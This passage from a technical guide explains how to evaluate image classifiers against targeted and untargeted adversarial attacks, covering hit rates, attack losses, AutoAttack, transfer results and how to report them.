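The hit rate also depends on which targets the evaluator picks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways of choosing them. In the average case, the evaluator draws a wrong label at random. In the best case, the evaluator attacks every wrong label and reports the easiest to reach, and in the worst case, the hardest.

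"Best" and "worst" here mean best and worst for the attacker, so a defender should worry most about the best case. It amounts to an untargeted attack, since the easiest wrong label to reach is also the easiest error to cause. For the 100 photographs in the example above, the success rate would be 60% in the best case and 0.3% in the average case. It would be zero in the worst case, because no photograph has all 999 wrong labels within reach.

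Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produced each target, without setting a budget, and their own attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the average size of that change for networks without a defence. Distances are Euclidean, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row comes from an attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

| Dataset and measure | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
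|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

On CIFAR-10, a random target took about twice as much change as the easiest one, and the hardest took three times as much. On ImageNet, those ratios were 3 and 7. The true ImageNet spread is probably wider, because Carlini and Wagner saved time by trying only 100 random targets for each photograph. Those 100 would include the easiest of the 999 wrong labels only about 10% of the time.

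More recent networks show a similar gap. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much squared distortion an attacker needs for a 90% success rate, using the most robust network at each image size. Averaged over target classes, forcing a chosen label took 2.2 to 3.9 times as much as causing an untargeted error, and the hardest target class took 3.0 to 6.5 times as much. Taking square roots to compare distances gives ratios of about 1.5 to 2.0 and 1.7 to 2.5. The datasets had only 10 to 30 classes, so the tests did not measure how hard the hardest of 999 labels would be. The researchers also used "worst case" more narrowly, to mean the one class that was hardest over the whole dataset, whereas Carlini and Wagner looked for the hardest label for each image.

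Some target labels can be far easier to hit than the average one. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks ImageNet networks with a small image filter, tuned to cause errors of any kind. When the filter could distort the images only slightly, 39.1% of its successes against one network produced the label "window screen", and the next most common label accounted for 1.6%. An even spread would have given each label about 0.1%. With more distortion allowed, "swing" was the most common label, at 20.1%, and "window screen" was rare.

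An evaluator who draws targets at random will pick "window screen" about once in 999 attacks, so the model's weakness to that target will hardly affect the average hit rate. But an attacker who can choose the target can pick it every time. If the threat model allows that, the evaluator should report hit rates for individual labels as well as the average.

### Why measured hit rates are too low

The limits on e assume an ideal attacker. Real attackers can fail to produce the target label even when an allowed perturbation would produce it. They may also fail to cause any error at all, but a chosen label is usually harder to produce, so a weak attack can make an undefended network look partially robust.

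A weak attack can make a network look partially robust, as Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results show. They tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient, on the same undefended network. They tested many step sizes and counted a success however large the change was. The method caused an error on every photograph, but it hit a random target only 2% of the time and never hit the hardest target. A version that takes many small steps also caused an error every time, but it hit 99% of random targets and 98% of the hardest ones.

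Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on the output probabilities of another, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On a network with ten labels, nine are wrong for any image, so if an ideal attacker had hit its target only 0.5% of the time, the untargeted error rate could not have exceeded 4.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached every target on every image they tried. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the average distance between the original and altered images was 0.60, compared with 0.33 on an undefended network. The attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so their 100% success rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence added almost no protection.

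On ImageNet, even a strong attack can miss an easy label because there are too many to try. AutoAttack, the set of attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, targets the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two photographs for which AutoAttack found no error. A different method of choosing targets succeeded on both, using labels ranked 18th and 52nd by score. In such cases, the evaluator overestimates robust accuracy and underestimates the hit rate.

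A hit rate of zero can be especially misleading. The organisers of a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders scored defences by the number of correct labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that they also looked up each attack's lowest score against any defence, which was zero for every targeted attack. Each targeted attack had therefore failed completely against at least one defence, but another attack, or the same team with a different goal, might still have broken that defence.

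### A template for a results table

A table of results should keep the three outcomes separate and include an untargeted attack. The table below continues the invented example of a network that gives the attacker's label for 30 of 1,000 images. The network has ten labels, each image has a random target, and the budget is the same in every run.

| Run | Target hits | Other errors | Correct | No label |
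|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11 | 89 | 900 | 0 |
| Random target | 30 | 250 | 720 | 0 |
| Untargeted | – | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Worst result for each image | – | 620 | 380 | 0 |

The first row contains hits because the network mislabels 100 images even without an attack. Each wrong label has a one in nine chance of matching a randomly drawn target, so about 11 match by chance. A reader can discount these hits when judging the attack.

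The untargeted attack has no target, so all its errors go in the second column. In the last row, an image counts as correct only if the network labelled it correctly in every run. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image like this, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average. The network labelled 20 images correctly under the untargeted attack but not under the targeted one, so robust accuracy is at most 38%, not 40%.

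The last column is for defences that can refuse to classify an input. Whether a refusal counts as a success depends on the threat model. The organisers of the 2017 contest gave a defence no points when it produced no label. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to measure how refusals affect accuracy on clean inputs, since a defence could stop every attack by refusing every input.

Above the table, the evaluator should state the attack budget, what the attacker knows, how many labels the network has, how the targets were chosen and whether the totals include images that the network misclassified before the attack. If the targets were not random, or if some labels do more harm than others, a second table can show the number of hits for each pair of true label and target.

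The evaluator can also use the counts to check the targeted attack. In the example, the network first labelled 900 images correctly, and 520 of those got a wrong label in at least one run, so each of the 520 has at least one reachable wrong label. The 900 images have 8,100 possible pairs of image and wrong label, so an ideal attacker would hit random targets at least 520/8,100 of the time, or 6.4%. If 11 of the 30 hits were images that the network already gave the target label before the attack, the evaluator's attack hit only 19 of the 900, or 2.1%. A gap that large is very unlikely to come from the random choice of targets. The attack must have missed about two reachable targets for every one it hit, and the evaluator should strengthen it before publishing a hit rate.

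## Why an attack misses its target and still breaks the prediction

An attack can miss a reachable target because the evaluator ran it badly, but even a well-run attack often ends on a label that is neither correct nor the target. The change to the input may be large enough to raise another label's score above the correct label's, but too small to give the target the highest score.

### One boundary or all of them

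The decision boundary between two labels is the set of images for which their logits are equal. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attacker has to cross only one of the 999 boundaries between the true label and the others, while a targeted attacker has to raise the target's logit above all 999 others.

How far away a boundary lies depends on the margin and on how fast the margin shrinks as the pixels change. If each pixel may move by at most ε, then for small changes the boundary between the true label y and a label k comes within reach when ε is about

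(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇(z_y − z_k)‖₁

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the margin's gradient over all pixels. An untargeted attacker can go for whichever label gives the smallest value. A targeted attacker has no such choice, and may cross the boundary of a nearer label on the way.

Suppose the logits are 10 for the true label, 9 for a similar neighbour and 4 for the target. One step of a targeted attack lowers the true label's logit by 1.5, raises the target's by 1.6 and leaves the neighbour's unchanged. The table shows what happens if every later step has the same effect.

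| Steps | True label | Neighbour | Target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | True label |
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 5.6 | Neighbour |
| 2 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 | Neighbour |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | Neighbour |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 10.4 | Target |

The neighbour's logit is the highest from about two-thirds of a step until just after the third step. If the attack's budget runs out in that range, the attack misses its target but the prediction is still wrong. The range is wide here, ending nearly five times as far out as it starts, because the neighbour's logit never falls. In measurements by Carlini and Wagner and by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, reaching a typical target took about 1.5 to 3 times as much change to the input as causing the easiest error.

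Researchers who study targeted attacks often track the targeted margin, which *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) defines as the target's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. In the example, the first step moves this margin from −0.73 to −0.59. The attack has made some progress but still fails, and you can't tell from these two values that the prediction has gone from right to wrong.

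### Suppression and promotion

The step in the example did two things. It suppressed the evidence for the true label and promoted the evidence for the target. The usual loss for a targeted attack, −log p_t, where p_t is the target's probability, rewards both. Its gradient pushes the target's logit up with weight 1 − p_t and pushes every other logit down with a weight equal to that label's probability. At the start of the example, the downward weights are 0.73 for the true label and 0.27 for the neighbour. After one step they are 0.37 and 0.61, so the attack turns its main effort against the neighbour only once the neighbour is already winning. (These are pressures on the logits. The attacker can change only pixels, which affect many logits together.)

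An untargeted attack that maximises −log p_y also promotes a wrong label, but mainly whichever one is already close. In the example, over 99% of its upward push goes to the neighbour.

A defence could in principle block promotion without blocking suppression. If it held the target's logit at 4.0 while the true label's still fell by 1.5 per step, the network would output the neighbour after one step and the attacker would never get the target. If a defence blocked only suppression, the true label would stay at 10.0 and lead until the target overtook it in the fourth step, and the network would make no other error before then.

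Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tried to measure the two effects. They took successful targeted attacks on two undefended ImageNet networks and divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. They then removed the attacker's change from one square at a time. The rise in the true label's logit, d_0, measures how much that square had suppressed the true label, and the fall in the target's logit, d_t, measures how much it had promoted the target. They compared the two with the ratio

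r = log₂(d_t / d_0)

A square with r above 1 mainly promotes the target label, since d_t is more than twice d_0, and a square with r below −1 mainly suppresses the original label. In an attack that changed the prediction from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing squares were on the spaniel's face, and the promoting squares were on the regions that supported the bullfrog label. In an attack from "badger" to "computer", most squares mainly promoted the target label.

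Xu and colleagues also restricted an attack meant to change "flatworm" to "knot" to the region that mattered most for "flatworm". The attack then needed a much larger change, peaking at 1.2 instead of 0.25, presumably because it could no longer alter the places where it had been promoting "knot". They also examined units in another network that respond to recognisable objects. When an attack changed the label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", the deep units for lamps responded less and those for sofas responded more.

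This is fair evidence that promotion and suppression both occur, but weak evidence about their usual proportions. The statistics on 5,000 adversarial examples cover the two effects combined and where the changes fall, while the evidence for how the effects divide comes mostly from individual images. The image-level tests also started from attacks that had hit their targets, so they cannot show what happens when an attack misses.

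The researchers also did not test whether a defence can stop one effect and leave the other. They suggested masking the sensitive units associated with the target label, which would act on promotion, and reported preliminary gains in robustness with a small loss of clean accuracy. However, a defender would have to guess the target label to use this method. The arithmetic makes it plausible that a partially robust network blocks promotion but not suppression, though nobody in this line of work has confirmed this by experiment.

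### Attacks built on another network

Transfer attacks often miss their target label because the attacker works from one network's decision boundaries and the victim has different ones. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that whether an altered image transfers depends only on where the victim's boundaries lie around it. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tried them on 100 copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights. Counting errors of any kind, the share of copies that an example fooled varied little among examples made from the same digit, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 over all the examples. Some digits apparently lie close to a boundary in most copies, so almost any successful change to them will transfer.

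In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues made the classic comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and hand-picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They built adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four. The average change was large, about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

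Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples built for one network left other networks between 5% and 39% accurate. Targeted examples always produced the target label on the network they were built for, but did so only 0% to 4% of the time on another network. Even when a match anywhere in the top five labels counted as a success, the rate never exceeded 11%.

Their geometric study suggests a reason for the difference. The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to one another, so the best direction of attack differed between networks. But on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, the boundaries around the correct label lined up closely, and the first wrong label along one network's gradient was "orange" for all three ResNet networks. When two networks both mislabelled an untargeted example built on one of the five, they also gave the same wrong label in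 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. An attacker who will accept a neighbouring label can rely on this agreement, but the networks agree much less in the part of the space where a distant target lies.

Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own set of labels. Of the examples built on a single network, 57% got labels unrelated to the original picture, but only 2% got labels close to the target. For examples built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. If the larger figures include the labels close to the target, the stronger attack hit the target more often but hardly changed the share of other errors, which was 55% with one network and 58% with four. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

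### Ensembles and single steps

The stronger attack used an ensemble, a group of networks attacked together. The attacker looks for an image x' that minimises

−log( Σ α_i · p_i(t | x') ) + λ · distance(x, x')

where p_i(t | x') is the probability that network i gives the target, the weights α_i add up to 1 and λ sets the penalty for a visible change. An image that only one network takes for the target scores badly, so the search favours places where the target regions of several networks overlap. Such a place is more likely to lie in the target region of a network the attacker has never seen.

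Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together and tested the resulting images on a fifth. The fifth network gave the attacker's chosen label for 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The three ResNets are similar, so including the other two in the attack probably raised the rate for each. The attack also made larger changes, about 31 on average, but size alone does not explain the gain, because single-network attacks with changes of that size produced the chosen label on other networks only 0% to 5% of the time. Untargeted ensemble attacks needed changes of only about 17 to reduce the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less.

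One-step attacks rarely hit a given label, even on the network they were built for. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves along it, so every image it can produce lies on a single line, whereas an attack with many steps can change direction at each step. On the planes that Liu and colleagues mapped around the anemone fish image, the networks gave between 9 and 21 different labels out of 1,000. A line within such a plane can cross at most that many labels, so it is unlikely to reach a randomly chosen target. A longer step does not help if the line never enters the target's region, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that a one-step attack of any length hit a random target only 2% of the time.

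### The 2017 contest

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports results for both goals against many defences. The attackers could not query the defences, and the organisers scored everyone on 5,000 secret images with budgets of 4/255 to 16/255.

| Track | Entries | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | Any wrong label, over all defences | 0.782 |
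| Targeted attack | 65 | The target label, over all defences | 0.402 |
| Defence | 107 | The correct label, over all attacks | 0.953 |

The TSAIL team won all three tracks. Its defence scored 0.953 on average because many of the attacks it faced were weak. Against the attack it handled worst, it classified only 11.8% of the images correctly.

The targeted score of 0.402 looks high beside the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found for single networks, but a good part of it probably came from defences whose inner workings the attackers in effect knew. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed them at a handful of well-known public networks, and many contestants had built their defences on such networks. FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track, tested ten attacks built on single networks against other networks. The attacks lowered the other networks' accuracy but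 almost never produced the target label.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used image augmentation in the untargeted attack. Before computing each gradient, Huang applied a small random distortion to the image, similar to a slight change in camera angle, so that the attack wouldn't depend on the exact position of each pixel. When Huang tried this in the targeted attack, the altered images got the target label far less often, even on networks the attack had full access to, but they were typically still misclassified. Huang left augmentation out of the targeted entry.

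Huang gave no figures for this, and later work limits what one can conclude from it. The 3D-printed turtle attack also averaged over random views, and it produced its target label most of the time. The contest allowed five seconds of computing per image, and Huang reported that untargeted attacks on undefended networks usually succeeded within three or four steps. A target label that has to score highest under every distortion takes longer to reach, so the augmented attacks may have stopped while the neighbouring class still scored highest.

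Defenders used transformations as well. The team that came second in the defence track randomly resized each image, padded it with a random border and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. An adversarially trained network scored 0.924 with these steps and 0.773 without them. The team reasoned that a perturbation fitted closely to one network's weights would not survive the resizing. The score counts correct labels, so turning target hits into other errors would not have raised it. The published scores do not separate the remaining errors into target hits and others.

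### Slightly robust source networks

In 2021, Springer and colleagues showed that the choice of source network matters as much as the search method. They built targeted attacks on versions of ResNet50 that had received different amounts of adversarial training, then tried them on other ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images with random targets, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, with a random transformation at each step. The source network in the last column of the table was trained to resist a change ten times as large as the source network in the previous column was.

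| Network under attack | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

All figures are target hit rates. VGG16 and the source are convolutional networks, while ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The hit rate against convolutional networks peaked with a slightly robust source and then fell. Attacks on the transformers benefited from a somewhat more robust source. Attacks from an ordinary source failed against adversarially trained networks, but attacks from more robust sources did much better.

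Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. Ordinary networks rely partly on small patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily change. They hypothesise that many of these are pieces of larger patterns that people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on images in which only the small patterns matched the label, then tested it on images in which only the large patterns did. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 21% to 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter control, where the large patterns matched the wrong label during training, accuracy was 11% to 32%.

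On this account, a slightly robust source network does not respond to the most fragile patterns. To push it toward the target class, the attacker has to add something closer to a real feature of that class, which other networks also respond to. If the source network is too robust, it does not respond to small patterns that other networks still use, so the attacker no longer changes them.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) got targeted attacks to transfer under conditions that seem even less favourable. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, they attacked networks that shared no labels with the source. They worked out which source labels corresponded to the victim's target, and aimed at those.

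### When most targets transfer

On small images, targeted attacks can transfer between networks without any special method. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) ran ten steps of ordinary targeted PGD on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, then tested the resulting images on a freshly trained ResNet18. The attacks produced the same target label on the new network 52.1% of the time when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, and 82.5% of the time when the limit was instead a Euclidean distance of 2.5.

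These rates are far above those of Liu and colleagues, but the conditions were much easier for the attacker. The source and victim models had the same design and training data, and each image had only nine possible wrong labels, compared with 999 in ImageNet. The Euclidean limit of 2.5 was also loose. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, so this limit allows a larger overall change than a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

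Nakkiran then changed only the direction of each step. The new attack pushed the source network towards the target while keeping ten other ResNet18s on the correct label:

step direction = −( ∇L(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇L(f_i, x, y) )

Here f is the source network, the f_i are the ten others and L is the loss for the given label. The attack still hit its target on the source about 99% of the time. On a network not used in the search, it hit the target in 0.8% of cases under the per-pixel budget and 1.7% under the Euclidean one. The earlier per-pixel rate was 52.1%, with the same networks, images and budget. An evaluator therefore can't learn much about the victim from a low rate of targeted transfer without also trying attacks designed to transfer.

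### Transfer in 2026

All of these transfer experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and better attacks have since overturned some of their findings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255. L2T, one of the strongest for both goals, learns at each step which image transformations to apply before computing the gradient. The table compares its results from a ResNet-50 source with those of a basic untargeted attack that uses no techniques to improve transfer.

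| Network or defence under attack | Basic attack, any error | L2T, any error | L2T, target hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 42.1% | 2.9% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 80.2% | 2.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 48.6% | 0.2% |

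The first three rows are undefended networks, where the old rule that targets almost never transfer no longer holds. On Visformer, a transformer with some convolutional layers, the targeted version of L2T hit its target more often than the untargeted version caused any error. Every target hit is also an error, so the untargeted search must have been weaker. It had 10 steps, while the targeted search had 300. HGD, the denoiser TSAIL used to win the defence track in 2017, now fails against both kinds of attack.

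The last four rows still show far more errors than hits, but that gap can overstate partial robustness. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 39.7% of photographs under the basic attack and about as many under other weak attacks, though it would probably get most of those wrong without any attack. L2T adds only about 9 percentage points, so the network resisted most untargeted transfer attacks too. DiffPure and NRP, which both try to clean the image before classification, are better examples of partial robustness. Against DiffPure, L2T caused 33 points more errors than the basic attack but hit the target only 2.9% of the time. These results come from attacks built on a single ordinary ResNet-50, and an attacker with access to the defence may do better.

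The targeted success rate still depends heavily on the choice of attack. Under the same budget and from the same source, SU, a method designed for targeted transfer, hit the target on VGG-16 6.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for L2T. Ensemble attacks also vary widely. The plain ensemble method hit the target on four transformers at most 0.9% of the time, although its untargeted version caused errors on 32% to 68% of the images. MBA, which samples many variants of a network, hit the target on the same four transformers 15% to 69% of the time. An evaluator who tried only the plain ensemble could have concluded that ordinary transformers were partially robust.

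One result in the benchmark, if correct, would change the conclusion about defended networks. Wang and colleagues report that an attack called OPS has a targeted success rate of 45.2% against adversarial training, while no other targeted attack they tested exceeds 0.3%. OPS scores only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. It would be very surprising for an attack to hit its target more often on a defended network than on an undefended one, and 45.2% is close to the rates at which untargeted attacks cause errors on the defended network. The OPS figures against the defences may therefore count any wrong label as a success. Rerunning the attack and counting target hits separately would show whether the figures can be relied on.

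## Choosing the attacks and checking that they worked

The attacker's goal determines which errors count, but the evaluator can use any method that finds them. When an evaluator combines the results of targeted attacks to measure robust accuracy, the target label only guides the search and any misclassification counts, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues state in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

### The losses

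PGD follows the gradient of a loss. If the loss can rise without bringing the network closer to an error, even an attack that maximizes it perfectly may fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they blame inconsistent losses for many faulty evaluations. The table lists the usual losses, where z_y is the logit of the true label and z_t is the logit of the target label.

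| Loss | Formula | The attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | log(Σ_j e^(z_j)) − z_y | raises it |
| Targeted cross-entropy | log(Σ_j e^(z_j)) − z_t | lowers it |
| Untargeted margin | (max over i ≠ y of z_i) − z_y | raises it |
| Multi-targeted | z_t − z_y, with a new t in each run | raises it |
| Targeted margin | z_t − (max over i ≠ t of z_i) | raises it |

The untargeted margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with the multi-targeted loss, which compares the true label with one wrong label at a time. Suppose an altered image of a dog has logits of 3 for dog, 4 for frog and 5 for cat. A run aimed at frog has made its loss positive, because frog beats dog, but the network predicts cat. The run has succeeded in a test of robust accuracy but failed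 in a test of the target hit rate. For the second test, the evaluator should instead use the targeted margin, which is positive only if frog beats every other label. Carlini and Wagner use a version of this loss with a confidence setting, κ, which makes the search continue until the target leads by κ.

Cross-entropy can fail for a purely numerical reason. Its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the correct label, and if that label's probability is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein, who introduced the AutoAttack package in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing all the logits by the same constant changes none of a network's answers, but here it was enough to make PGD far more effective.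 They therefore designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. On another defence, an untargeted attack with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the photographs correctly classified, while an untargeted attack with DLR and the same perturbation budget left 0.49%.

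No single loss is best on every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy sometimes did better. Using both losses in one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's improved untargeted attack (2026) develops this idea. It starts the search with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, and its best version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the label ranked tenth. With 100 steps and one start, it reduced a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy to 38.94%, compared with 39.59% for DLR alone and 44.06% for cross-entropy alone, in almost the same time. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 43.01%.

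### Why an untargeted search can miss an easy error

In a simplified example, a single number, δ, represents the dog photograph, and the attacker can set it anywhere from −1 to 1. The score for cat is 1 − 0.8δ below the score for dog, and the score for frog is 1 + 1.5δ below it. Raising δ to 1 brings cat as close to dog as it can get, which is still 0.2 below, while lowering δ to −1 puts frog 0.5 above dog.

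An untargeted search with the margin loss pushes the input toward whichever wrong label currently scores highest. If it starts at a positive δ, it pushes toward cat, ends at δ = 1 and fails to find the error. It fails half the time with one random start and a quarter of the time with two. Two targeted runs, one for cat and one for frog, always find the error.

Gowal and colleagues described an example of this shape and measured the effect on a million random linear classifiers with three labels. When an error was possible, untargeted PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong labels was within reach. Targeting each wrong label separately always found an error when one existed. An untargeted search is therefore most likely to miss errors in a partially robust network that blocks most target labels but leaves one or two open.

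They also prove that if the logits change linearly with the input and the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is under a per-pixel limit, one targeted run for each wrong label is certain to find the worst case. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, whereas the largest of several such differences can have local maxima that are not global.

Adversarially trained networks tend to be nearly linear around each image. On one such CIFAR-10 network, the multi-targeted attack with a single start per target did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. With equal computation, the multi-targeted attack was only modestly better, reducing the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for ordinary PGD. Ordinary PGD was slightly better on a network for handwritten digits that was much less linear.

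Those figures date from 2019, and a 2026 result complicates the preference for targeted runs. Scionis and colleagues collected attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error, and allowed each one to restart from random points or aim at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. They then divided 12,000 queries among these options by repeatedly choosing the one that gained most per query. (A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.) Under a limit on Euclidean distance, targeted runs received 4,700 of the queries. Under a per-pixel limit, they received only 100, while random restarts received 8,700. The result may not apply to PGD at a fixed budget, but it is a good reason to use restarts as well as targets.

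### AutoAttack, step by step

AutoAttack has been the standard test for robust accuracy since 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one start. It uses Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far.
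2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps on each of nine labels. These are the wrong labels with the highest logits on the unaltered image.
3. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, aimed at the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly after all four attacks.

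Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions for the second and third attacks because they did better in 35 of the 36 comparisons described earlier for Auto-PGD and 29 of the 32 for FAB. For Auto-PGD, the difference was usually less than 4 points, but it reached 12.48 on one defence. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted versions had nine runs per image and the untargeted ones had five. The counts exclude handwritten digits, where the targeted version left accuracy higher on six of nine networks for Auto-PGD and eight of nine for FAB. Square Attack did better than either on the digits, which is one reason for including it.

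Combining different attacks also protects against the failure of any one of them. Across 49 defences, targeted Auto-PGD was at most 12 points worse than the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The four attacks together gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 defences, and it was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

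By 2026, evaluators could do slightly better than AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, Scionis and colleagues matched or beat it on 12 of 13 unseen defences under a Euclidean limit and on 10 of 13 under a per-pixel limit. They scored each attack over a range of budgets, with 100 as the best result their full collection of attacks could achieve. Under the per-pixel limit, AutoAttack never trailed by as much as one point on any unseen defence, so it is still a sound starting point there.

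### The cost of covering 1,000 labels

Attacking nine target labels for 100 steps each takes 900 steps per image. Targeting all 999 wrong labels in ImageNet would take 99,900 steps per image, or about 100 million for a test set of 1,000 images, so an evaluator has to choose which labels to target. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting only the two wrong labels with the highest logits was more effective than untargeted PGD on three ImageNet networks, with the same amount of computation.

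A short list can still leave out a label that would have worked, as AutoAttack's list of nine did for the two photographs mentioned earlier. One compromise is to try nine targets on every image, then a longer list on the images the model still classifies correctly. If 300 of 1,000 photographs remain, trying 100 targets on each at 100 steps per target takes 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the whole set.

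Targeted FAB takes less computation than untargeted FAB. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 labels, while the targeted version uses only the boundary between the true label and the target.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid untargeted attack also saves time. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it gave a robust accuracy of 31.40% in 648 seconds, while nine targeted runs took 3,294 seconds to give 31.28%. The hybrid attack is therefore a good first test of robust accuracy, but it cannot measure a target hit rate.

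### The dispute over which attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) cites *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* for the opposite view, that untargeted attacks are stronger, and supports it with an experiment. An undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.3% classified 44.9% of the images correctly under PGD with random targets and 10.9% under untargeted PGD.

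Both claims can be true of the same network because they rest on different measures. Carlini and Wagner rank attacks by what they can achieve, and every image that gets the attacker's chosen label is also misclassified. Lindqvist ranks them by how many images the network still classifies correctly after a single run, and that number is usually higher when the attacker has to reach a random label.

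Neither claim shows how best to estimate robust accuracy. Finding out requires comparing one untargeted search with targeted runs at many labels, counting every error. Carlini and Wagner say in a footnote that an untargeted attack is more efficient than attacking every label and keeping the result closest to the original input, but often less accurate. The later AutoAttack comparisons mostly support this, though the digits are an exception.

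The Carlini and Wagner attack was very likely not working in Lindqvist's test, which probably explains some of the gap. With random targets, the attack left the undefended network 84.0% accurate, almost the same as with no attack, and a higher-confidence version left it 85.7% accurate. Carlini and Wagner had reached every random target on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and that success rate would leave almost no inputs correctly classified. Lindqvist's results are therefore weak evidence about how hard random targets are to reach.

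### Telling resistance from a failed attack

If a network is still accurate after an attack, either it resisted the attack or the attack did not work properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend a series of checks to distinguish the two cases. They also warn against following any list of checks mechanically, because a useless defence can pass them all.

| Check | What should happen if the attack works |
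|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same |
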